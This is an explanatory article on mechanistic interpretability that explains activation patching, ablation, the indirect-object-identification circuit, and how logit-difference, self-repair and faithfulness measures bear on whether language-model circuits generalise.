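# Testing whether language-model circuits generalise: logit-difference and activation-similarity measures

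## Circuits, activation patching and what it means for a circuit to generalise

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In language models, they often look for circuits. A circuit is a small subset of a model's components, together with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a particular task, such as continuing a repeated phrase or choosing the verb form that agrees with a subject. Researchers usually find a circuit with a narrow set of prompts, often a few sentence templates with the nouns changed. The same circuit may not account for what the model does on prompts with other wording, or on a related task. Some measures relevant to whether it does compare outputs, chiefly through the logit difference (how much higher the model scores the right answer than a chosen wrong one). Others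 compare activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes on the way to an output.

### The parts of a transformer

The models in this literature are transformers that predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, its embedding, and each layer then adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, and later layers receive the outputs of earlier ones only through these streams.

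A layer contains two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, uses them to mix the vectors at those positions, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream at the current position. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs are added together, so it makes sense to replace one head and leave the others unchanged. The MLP block passes the vector at each position separately through a layer of neurons and adds the result to the stream at that position.

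After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

Components affect one another only through the residual stream, so researchers can draw the whole model as a graph. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use heads and MLP blocks as the nodes and draw an edge wherever one component's output feeds into a later component. For Pythia-160m, a small open model with 12 layers of 12 heads, this gives 11,467 edges. A circuit is a subgraph of such a graph. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into nodes, so a node can be a head, a head at one token position, a single neuron or a learned feature.

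### Activation patching

The standard worked example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of such prompts.

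Researchers look for the components behind that preference with activation patching, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes as three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt above and the researcher stores its activations. The corrupted run uses a matched prompt with one detail changed: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now "John". In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its stored value from the clean run. The model computes everything downstream as usual. If the model's preference shifts back towards "Mary", that component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

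Zhang and Nanda scale the effect so that 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery of the clean one. In an invented example, the model scores "Mary" 3 points above "John" on the clean prompt, 3 below on the corrupted prompt, and 1.5 below after the patch. The patch recovers 1.5 of the 6 points between the two runs, so its effect is 0.25. The researcher then repeats this for each of the other 143 heads.

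Patching reveals only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Both prompts here are English, both call for a name next, and both contain a repeated name, so a component that detects only those features has the same activation in both runs, and patching it changes nothing. If the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names instead (Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink), it no longer contains a repeated name, and patching also reveals the components that detect repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend small changes for exploring a model and broad ones for confirming a circuit. They also state that a patching result holds only for the prompt distribution that produced it, which raises the question of whether the circuit generalises to other prompts.

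The corruption must also keep the input realistic. Some earlier studies added random noise to the embeddings of the key words instead of swapping them. Zhang and Nanda tried both methods on IOI and detected different sets of heads. Under noise, head 0.10 (layer 0, head 10) appeared to harm the model's performance, although Wang and colleagues had evidence that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur on real text, and they advise swapping words.

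Patching can be done in two directions. Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run (noising) tests whether the component is necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a toy circuit in which component C depends on components A and B. If C needs both, restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of them, restoring A repairs the output, but corrupting A has no effect because B still supplies the signal. A researcher who patches one component at a time, in one direction only, will therefore miss A and B in one of these two circuits. Denoising can also miss early components that matter, because an activation from late in the clean run already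 contains the effects of every clean component before it and can bring the behaviour back by itself.

### Ablation, and running a circuit by itself

Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation with an uninformative value. The crudest choice is zero, but zero has no special meaning inside the network, and later components may depend on the activation's usual average. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

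They used mean ablation instead, which replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of set matters a lot. If they had averaged over IOI prompts, the average would have preserved the information that one of the names occurs twice, which is most of what the task depends on. They therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, and did so separately for each sentence template so that each position kept its grammatical role.

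Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another prompt. When that prompt is the corrupted partner, this is the same as noising. Each substituted value is one the model produces on real text, though the combination of values in the patched run may still be unusual.

To test a circuit as a whole, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes a version in which the edges outside the circuit stay fixed at their values on the corrupted prompt, while the edges inside respond to the clean prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is its score as a share of the full model's score, after subtracting the score with everything ablated from both.

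### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. Their main tool was path patching, a finer form of activation patching that changes what one component passes to a chosen target and leaves its other connections alone. They found 26 attention heads in seven groups, which together identify the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

Duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend to the first and record its position. Induction heads also provide this information, using the output of previous token heads. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read this information and shift the name mover heads' attention away from "John". The name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the output.

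The remaining groups are negative name mover heads, which make the correct answer less likely, and backup name mover heads, which do little until the regular name mover heads are disabled and then take over the copying. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. As in the toy example, either group is enough on its own. The circuit also depends on MLP blocks outside it, which Wang and colleagues left running throughout. Without the MLP blocks after the first layer, the model cannot do the task.

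### Three claims about a circuit, and one about the model

A claim that such a circuit generalises may mean only that it holds on new prompts from the same templates, with different names, places and objects. Researchers routinely check this with a held-out test set. But a circuit can perform well on new samples even when a second search, run on those samples, returns a somewhat different circuit. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that rate text, circuits from two halves of the same data shared 65–80% of their edges.

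A stronger claim is that the circuit holds on prompt variants, which keep the task but change the wording, length, complexity or subject matter. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests a variant that inserts "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and the point where John gives the drink. Both names now occur twice, so the procedure of discarding repeated names leaves no name to output.

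The strongest claim about generalisation is that a circuit also works on other tasks. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on addition and entity binding. In the entity-binding task, the prompt describes several objects in lettered boxes, and the model must name the object in one of them. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than ablating everything. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition.

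None of these claims follows from the model itself generalising. On the prompt with two Marys and two Johns, GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary", by about 89% to 11% when only the two names are compared. Nainani and colleagues point out that such a success doesn't show how the model produced the answer. The same components may be doing the same thing, they may be behaving differently, or other components may be producing the answer.

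There is evidence that the last of these happens. Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small and found that the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. Rai and colleagues took 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models and tested each variant's circuit on the other variant's prompts. The circuits worked in both directions in 43 pairs, in only one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. The 86 one-way results are hard to interpret, because they could also occur if one variant's mechanism contained the other's. The 7 pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other variant's prompts are the clearest sign of separate mechanisms, but they are a small share of the total.

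Other results point towards reuse. In *Judge Circuits*, rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as drawing new data did, although also renaming the prompt's field labels reduced edge overlap by a further 10 to 25 percentage points. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared two styles of prompting for the same tasks and found that, on average, they shared 73% of one class of attention heads. The results probably differ partly because the studies counted different things. Heads recur more readily than the particular edges between them. In *Judge Circuits*, at least 45% of components were shared in every comparison, even where edge overlap had dropped to roughly the level found between different tasks.

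### Structure, function and representation

Bayat Makou and colleagues explicitly distinguish counting heads, counting edges and testing outputs, and they compare circuits along three axes.

The structures of two circuits are usually compared with the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts they share divided by the number of distinct parts across both. Two circuits of ten edges each with six in common score 6/14, or about 0.43. Function concerns a circuit's output, and the direct test is transfer, which means running a circuit found under one condition on prompts from another without searching again. Representation concerns the activations. One can measure the similarity between two activation vectors or between whole sets of them (centred kernel alignment, CKA, is a common choice for sets), or swap activations between two inputs and check whether the output follows the input that supplied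 them. Such a swap is called an interchange intervention, and it is activation patching used for a different purpose.

Overlap takes by far the least computation to measure, but Rai and colleagues' pairs suggest that it is a weak guide to function. The median edge overlap was 0.54 for pairs whose circuits worked in both directions and 0.55 for pairs where only one direction worked. It fell only to 0.45 where neither did.

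A circuit's structure can also differ between prompts while its representations stay similar, or the reverse, and the IOI circuit has an example of each. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compares prompts that mention the recipient first ("Mary and John ... John gave") with prompts that mention the giver first ("John and Mary ... John gave"). Head 3.2 on the giver-first prompts and head 4.7 on the recipient-first prompts carry closely matching signals, but a count of shared heads would list them as a difference. Name mover head 9.9 does the same job in the circuits for both orders, so the same count would list it as a match. However, the signals it receives under the two orders have a negative cosine similarity, meaning that the vectors point in broadly opposite directions.

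## The logit difference: what it measures and what it cannot see

To test what a circuit does, researchers measure how well the model performs the task before and after they patch or ablate part of it. Most often they use the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of one chosen wrong answer, called the foil. In the IOI task, the correct answer is "Mary" and the foil is "John".

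### The odds between two answers

The softmax function makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. The constant of proportionality is the same for every token, so it cancels in the ratio of two probabilities. The logit difference is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds between the two answers:

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = ln( P(Mary) / P(John) )

A logit difference of 0 means "Mary" and "John" are equally likely. A difference of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1 for "Mary" (e³ ≈ 20.1), and −3 means about 20 to 1 for "John". Each additional point multiplies the odds for "Mary" by about 2.7. A single logit can't be interpreted this way, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting one logit from another cancels that number.

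The odds compare only these two tokens. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on IOI, or odds of about 35 to 1, yet the model gave the right name a mean probability of only 49%. Most of the remaining probability presumably went to words other than the two names.

### Why the contributions of components add

At the last position, the final residual stream is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the components. The model normalises this vector, dividing it by a measure of the typical size of its entries, then takes its dot product with each vocabulary token's output vector to get that token's logit. The logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is therefore the dot product of the normalised vector with a single direction, the output vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John".

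McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write out this calculation and show that the logits are linear in the layers' outputs as long as the scale stays fixed. With c₁, c₂ and so on for the outputs of the components, d for the direction (including the normalisation's learned weights) and σ for the scale:

logit difference = (c₁·d + c₂·d + … + cₙ·d) / σ

GPT-2's normalisation, LayerNorm, also subtracts the vector's mean and adds learned constants, but the sum can still be split into parts. Suppose that four components have dot products of 8, 4, −3 and 1 with d, and that the scale is 2.5. The dot products total 10, so dividing by the scale gives a logit difference of 4, to which the components contribute 3.2, 1.6, −1.2 and 0.4. Researchers call this breakdown direct logit attribution. Probabilities can't be split this way, because one component's effect on a probability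 depends on the contributions of all the others.

The fixed scale is an approximation, because removing a component changes the stream and hence its scale. If the scale in the example falls to 2 when the first component is removed, the new logit difference is 2/2 = 1, not the 0.8 the breakdown predicts. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 text sequences. They compared each head's contribution at the fixed scale with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream and recomputed the scale. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the true effect. The error was zero in a copy of the model they had fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm.

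That is a large error for a method in common use, but Baroni and colleagues tracked one logit, so the result doesn't apply directly to a logit difference. Rescaling multiplies all remaining contributions by the same factor, so the error in a logit difference depends on how much of the difference remains after the removal. In the example it is only 0.2.

### Five metrics on one example

The alternatives to the logit difference are the probability of the correct answer, the logarithm of that probability, top-1 accuracy (whether the correct answer is the model's highest-scoring token) and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence compares the whole output distribution before and after a change. It takes the log of each token's old probability divided by its new one, then averages these logs, weighted by the old probabilities. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

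The table gives all five for an invented model with a vocabulary of three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "the".

| Change to the model | Logits (Mary, John, the) | Logit difference | P(Mary) | ln P(Mary) | Top answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 2, 4 | 3 | 71% | −0.35 | Mary | 0 |
| "Mary" falls by 2 | 3, 2, 4 | 1 | 24% | −1.41 | the | 0.47 |
| Both names fall by 2 | 3, 0, 4 | 3 | 27% | −1.33 | the | 0.46 |
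| "John" rises by 2 | 5, 4, 4 | 1 | 58% | −0.55 | Mary | 0.13 |

Lowering the logit for "Mary" has the same effect on the logit difference as raising the logit for "John", but only lowering "Mary" changes the top answer. Lowering both logits equally leaves the logit difference at 3, even though every other metric changes substantially and the model stops producing a name.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference mainly because components work by adding to the residual stream. A component that lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the rest of the model does. Its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Log-probability behaves better, but it flattens out once the correct answer is the top guess, even if the logit difference keeps growing.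 Accuracy changes only when an answer crosses a threshold, so whichever component happens to push the answer across can appear responsible for the whole change.

One example uses GPT-2 medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", with patching at successive layers. The rank of the correct answer jumps near layer 15 and is otherwise insensitive. Near layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference corresponds to a jump in probability, after which both probability and log-probability level off.

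Some heads reduce the logit difference, so a circuit that leaves them out can match or exceed the full model's logit difference while omitting much of what the model does. KL divergence has the advantage of penalising departures from the full model's output in either direction. However, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, it also tracks a lot of variation unrelated to the task.

### How much the choice of metric changes the findings

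Zhang and Nanda tested whether these differences matter in practice. In one experiment, they used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". An earlier hypothesis holds that the model retrieves such facts mostly in its MLP blocks at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP outputs, five adjacent layers at a time, and divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens. When they corrupted prompts by swapping the subject, this ratio was 4.33 with probability as the metric and 1.22 with the logit difference. When they instead added random noise to the subject's embeddings, it was 1.74 with probability and 0.77 with the logit difference.

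The same patches on the same model strongly support the hypothesis under one metric but hardly support it under the other. With noise corruption, the logit difference even shows more of the effect at the middle tokens. A peak around layer 16, which had been part of the evidence for the hypothesis, was also two to five times as high with noise as with swapping.

On IOI, the logit difference detected head 11.10 in GPT-2 small, but probability did not. This head is one of the two negative name movers, which reduce the model's preference for the correct name. In the corrupted run, the model gave "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. On the negative side that threshold was −0.027, and head 11.10 scored −0.022. When they replaced all the names with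 unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005 and probability missed both negative heads, while the logit difference, which has no lower limit, still detected them.

In these experiments, however, the choice of which names to corrupt mattered more than the metric. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name mover heads when they corrupted the second "John", whichever metric they used, but they found all three with almost every technique when they instead corrupted the two names in the opening clause.

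Zhang and Nanda advise using the logit difference instead of probability. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and only patched clean activations into corrupted runs, so their evidence supports the metric less strongly in larger models or in ablation tests. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, since each takes almost no extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics disagree. They think accuracy is better suited to confirming a finished circuit than to searching for one.

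### When the margin shrinks but the answer stays

A later study compared the logit difference with top-1 accuracy under ablation. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, examined three open models that each use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its 7 billion parameters on any one token. There were four tasks:

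- IOI.
- Greater-than, where the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.
- Successor sequences, such as days of the week.
- Variable binding, where the prompt gives the home cities of two people and the model must recall one of them.

For each task, Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the damage with that from doing the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

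In OLMoE on IOI, Xu ablated the five heads that best fitted the S-inhibition pattern of attending from the end of the prompt to the subject's name. The logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95, or from odds of about 52 to 1 to odds of 2.6 to 1, but top-1 accuracy rose by 0.6 points. In OLMo on greater-than, ablating the five heads that attended most to the starting year reduced the logit difference by 1.98, from about 5. Top-1 accuracy fell by 0.6 points, from 99.6%.

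Anyone who measured only accuracy would have concluded that neither set of heads did anything. Xu infers that top-1 accuracy is the wrong main metric for ablation studies. Xu also proposes that OLMoE's name mover heads determine which token has the highest logit, while its S-inhibition heads determine the margin. The second claim seems too strong for the evidence. S-inhibition heads suppress the repeated name, so removing them should mostly raise the logit of "John". That would narrow the gap between the names without affecting whether "Mary" has the highest logit, as in the last row of the invented table. The separate logits of the two names would show whether this happened.

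The right name was the top answer on only 58.6% of prompts before the ablation, and the ablation barely changed that share. Xu therefore overstates the result in writing that the right name remains the top answer on nearly every prompt.

### Is the foil the right rival?

The 58.6% also matters for the logit difference. OLMoE scored the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, so by the logit difference it does IOI almost perfectly. On about 41% of prompts, though, function words or punctuation outscored both names. Comparing the right name with "John" therefore tests whether the model can tell the two people apart, but not whether it will produce the answer.

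The choice of foil can change which components look important. If the foil in the invented table were "the", the logit difference would start at 1. Lowering the logits of both names would reduce it to −1, and raising the logit of "John" would leave it unchanged. The change that had no effect with the original foil would now have one, and vice versa.

Using "John" as the foil also assumes that anything raising both names' logits equally is irrelevant. Zhang and Nanda argue that a head that boosts every name is important to the model but doesn't help work out which name is correct, so a good metric should cancel its effect. That is reasonable if the circuit is meant to explain the choice between names, but the metric leaves out part of the behaviour if the circuit is meant to explain how the model completes the sentence.

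The logit difference can miss a large change in a model's answers. Xu found that ablating OLMoE's previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, raised its top-1 accuracy on IOI by 26 points. The model already preferred the right name to the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, so almost all of the gain must have come from the right name overtaking words that aren't names, which the logit difference between the two names doesn't measure.

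Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can raise the logit difference merely by damaging the model, an irrelevant effect that cancellation does not remove. In the corrupted run the model strongly favours the wrong answer, and any damage that pushes its output towards uniform will weaken that preference. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A patch that damages the model so badly that both answers score the same brings the difference to 0, which counts as recovering half of the clean behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately to see whether the right one rose or the wrong one fell.

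### Answers of several tokens, and other tasks

The logit difference compares two tokens, but many answers are longer than one token. "New York" and "New Orleans" begin with the same token, so the logit difference there is 0 even if one answer is much more probable than the other. When the first tokens differ, the logit difference can favour the less probable answer. Suppose the first token of the right answer has a probability of 0.5 and the rest has a probability of 0.2 given that token, while the corresponding probabilities for the wrong answer are 0.4 and 0.9. The logit difference at the first token favours the right answer, but the full right answer has a probability of 0.10 and the full wrong answer 0.36.

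Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using only single-token names, and Xu applied the same restriction to all four tasks in three tokenisers. Their results therefore don't show whether the first token is a fair stand-in for the whole answer. The restriction also excludes some prompts. For example, Xu had to leave years beginning with 19 out of the greater-than task because the tokenisers merge their digits differently. Tests on the remaining prompts don't show whether a circuit also holds on the excluded ones.

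Comparisons between tasks also assume that the foil on one task has an equivalent on the other, which was not the case in Xu's study. On IOI the foil was the other name, and on variable binding it was the other city. Greater-than had no single foil, so Xu subtracted the average logit of all the earlier years from the average of all the later ones. For successor sequences, Xu reports the raw logit of the correct item, with no foil subtracted.

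Logit differences do not track accuracy across tasks. OLMoE had a logit difference of 3.95 and a top-1 accuracy of 58.6% on IOI, compared with 1.15 and 91% on variable binding. They do not always track accuracy across models either. On variable binding, OLMo had a larger logit difference than OLMoE (1.54) but a lower accuracy (79%). A one-point fall would remove about a quarter of OLMoE's logit difference on IOI but most of it on variable binding. This is one reason to divide a circuit's score by the full model's score, as faithfulness does, although dividing does not correct for differences between foils.

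Xu's baselines also call for some caution. Xu reports that GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on only 57% of IOI prompts, and attributes this to the model's size. Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% on the same model, so the prompts or the scoring must differ.

### Self-repair

Even with a well-chosen foil, the change in the logit difference after an ablation can understate a component's contribution, because later components may make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. The best-known case is the backup name mover heads in the IOI circuit.

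McGrath and colleagues studied how later layers compensate for an ablated layer in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each attention layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with the normalisation scale fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they resample-ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the ablation also deprives later layers of information.

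McGrath and colleagues found two causes of self-repair. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often increased its contribution, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that contributes 1 point would appear to contribute 0.3. They found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout as a possible cause of backup heads.

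*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) showed that self-repair also happens when single heads are ablated and on ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in Pythia-1B showed self-repair across a million tokens of the model's training data. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied widely from token to token for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, and so the model did better without the head.

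Some of this repair involves no other component. Removing a head tends to shrink the final residual stream, so the model divides what is left by a smaller scale and every remaining contribution grows. This is why, in the four-component example above, the first component contributed 3.2 points but removing it lowered the logit difference by only 3.0. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the change of scale explains up to roughly 30% of self-repair, a figure they treat as indicative. How often the scale falls depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the scale fell in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

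In other cases, ablating a head also removes a later component's opposing effect. Suppose a head adds 1 point to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response to the head's output. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of neurons in the last MLP block that behave like this, with different neurons involved on different prompts. The 0.3 drop may not underestimate the head's importance, since 0.3 is also the net amount that the head and neuron add to the logit in the intact model.

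Such opposition may be routine. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer's output partly reverses the previous layer's output even without ablation, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two. When they varied the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match, so ablating the first layer should also weaken the correction. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain the backup heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit.

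McGrath and colleagues, like Rushing and Nanda, tracked the logit of one token rather than the difference between two. The logit difference measures only repair that favours one answer over the other, so it does not change if later components restore the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount.

How much this repair distorts a circuit depends on what the ablation is for. Rushing and Nanda argue that finding a circuit only requires deciding whether each component belongs, and that a few components matter so much more than the rest that even a sizeable proportional drop in their estimated effects won't change which ones count as important. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise expect that when 70% of an effect is repaired, the remaining 30% will usually be visible. But repair can change whether borderline components are included, which matters for generalisation. Because the amount of repair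 varies between prompts, a head can make the same contribution on two sets of prompts and pass the threshold for inclusion on only one. The two searches would then return different circuits for what may be the same mechanism.

Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, freezing the normalisation scale during the ablation, or using path patching instead of patching whole components. Ablating suspected substitutes together can also reveal effects that single ablations miss. In Pythia 1B, Xu found that removing the name mover heads alone raised IOI accuracy by 7 points, which suggests that the model doesn't need them, and that removing the S-inhibition heads alone lowered it by 33 points. Removing both groups lowered accuracy by 53 points and reduced the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name now had the higher logit on average.

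## Faithfulness scores: turning logit differences into a verdict on a circuit

Suppose a researcher ablates everything outside a circuit and measures a logit difference of 2.7 on IOI. That number means little by itself. It may be nearly all of the model's preference for the right name or only half of it, and some preference may survive even when nothing is left intact. A faithfulness score compares the circuit with both of these reference points. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as:

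F = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the mean logit difference over a set of prompts, and the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. If m is 3.0 for the full model, 0.2 for the empty circuit and 2.7 for the circuit, then F = 2.5/2.8 ≈ 0.89, so the circuit recovers 89% of the logit difference that the model's components add. The same formula gives a transfer score when the circuit comes from one set of prompts and all three means come from another.

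### The empty circuit sets the zero

The empty circuit's score depends on what replaces the ablated activations. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, corrupt IOI prompts by changing the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally". This makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely, so the empty circuit scores close to 0. If the researcher changes the second "John" to "Mary" instead, the correct answer to the corrupted prompt becomes "John", and the empty circuit scores around −3.

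A circuit that doesn't distinguish between the two names has a logit difference of 0. Its faithfulness is 0 with "Sally" in the corrupted prompts, but 3/6 = 0.5 with "Mary". A reader who sees only the 0.5 might conclude that the circuit performs half the task.

Some studies leave out the empty circuit. Wang and colleagues compared their IOI circuit's logit difference directly with the full model's and found that it was 87% as large.

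### Scores above 1 and below 0

F can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. As Rai and colleagues note, it exceeds 1 when the circuit outperforms the full model, and it falls below 0 when the circuit does worse than the empty circuit.

A score above 1 usually means that the circuit leaves out components that lower the logit difference, such as the negative name movers in IOI. If a model's helpful components add 4 points to the logit difference and its opposing components subtract 1, a circuit made of only the helpful ones scores 4/3 ≈ 1.33. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by the absolute size of their effect to keep opposing components in their circuits. They point out that choosing the edges with the most positive effects would give a better-performing circuit but would discard important components that lower performance.

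Published scores can be far from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of temporarily ambiguous sentences, reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in the small model Pythia-70m, and 0.07 and 0.23 for two circuits in a Gemma model. The nodes in these circuits were learned features. When the researchers lowered the threshold for including a feature, faithfulness moved slowly and unsteadily towards 1. This would be expected if some of the added features promote the right answer and others suppress it.

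### Small denominators

On a harder prompt variant, the model might score only 0.6, the empty circuit 0.2 and the circuit 0.9. Then F = 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. This looks far worse than the 0.89 on the easier prompts, yet the circuit's score is 0.3 away from the model's in both cases, below it on the easier prompts and above it on the harder ones. F is much further from 1 on the harder prompts because the denominator has fallen from 2.8 to 0.4.

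Sampling error grows in the same way. An error of 0.1 in the circuit's mean logit difference shifts F by 0.04 on the easy prompts and by 0.25 on the hard ones. If the model does no better than the empty circuit, the score stops making sense. For example, if the mean logit difference is 0.1 for the model, 0.2 for the empty circuit and 0 for the circuit, then F = 2, even though the circuit favours the right answer least.

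This is a problem for testing generalisation, because the prompts that test a circuit hardest are often those on which the model's own preference is weak. Researchers commonly drop such cases. Rai and colleagues restrict each model to tasks that it performs reasonably well. In a task where the model must name the category of an item ("diamonds, and other" calls for "gems"), Hanna and colleagues kept only the 198 prompts on which GPT-2 small gave the right answers at least 0.1 more probability than the wrong ones. Filtering keeps the denominator large, but the score then covers only prompts that the model handles well. Reporting the three raw means next to F would let readers judge the results on hard prompts too.

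### What a mean conceals

Suppose the model has a logit difference of 4 on nine prompts and −2 on a tenth, so its mean is 3.4. A circuit that gives 3.4 on all ten prompts has the same mean, so its faithfulness is exactly 1, whatever the empty circuit scores. But on the tenth prompt, the wrong name has the higher logit in the model and the right name has the higher logit in the circuit.

The scores of real circuits also vary a great deal from prompt to prompt. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) computed the percentage of the model's logit difference that the IOI circuit recovers on each prompt, without subtracting the empty circuit's logit difference. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was as wide as 50 percentage points. A few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because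 the model's own logit difference on them was close to 0. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they advise researchers to report the worst case as well as the mean.

The order of averaging also affects the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then took the ratio. When Miller and colleagues instead took the ratio for each prompt and then averaged, the score was substantially higher. Averaging the ratios can also lower a score. In the ten-prompt example, the circuit recovers 85% of the logit difference on nine prompts and −170% on the tenth, so the average of the ratios is about 60%, while the ratio of the averages is 100%.

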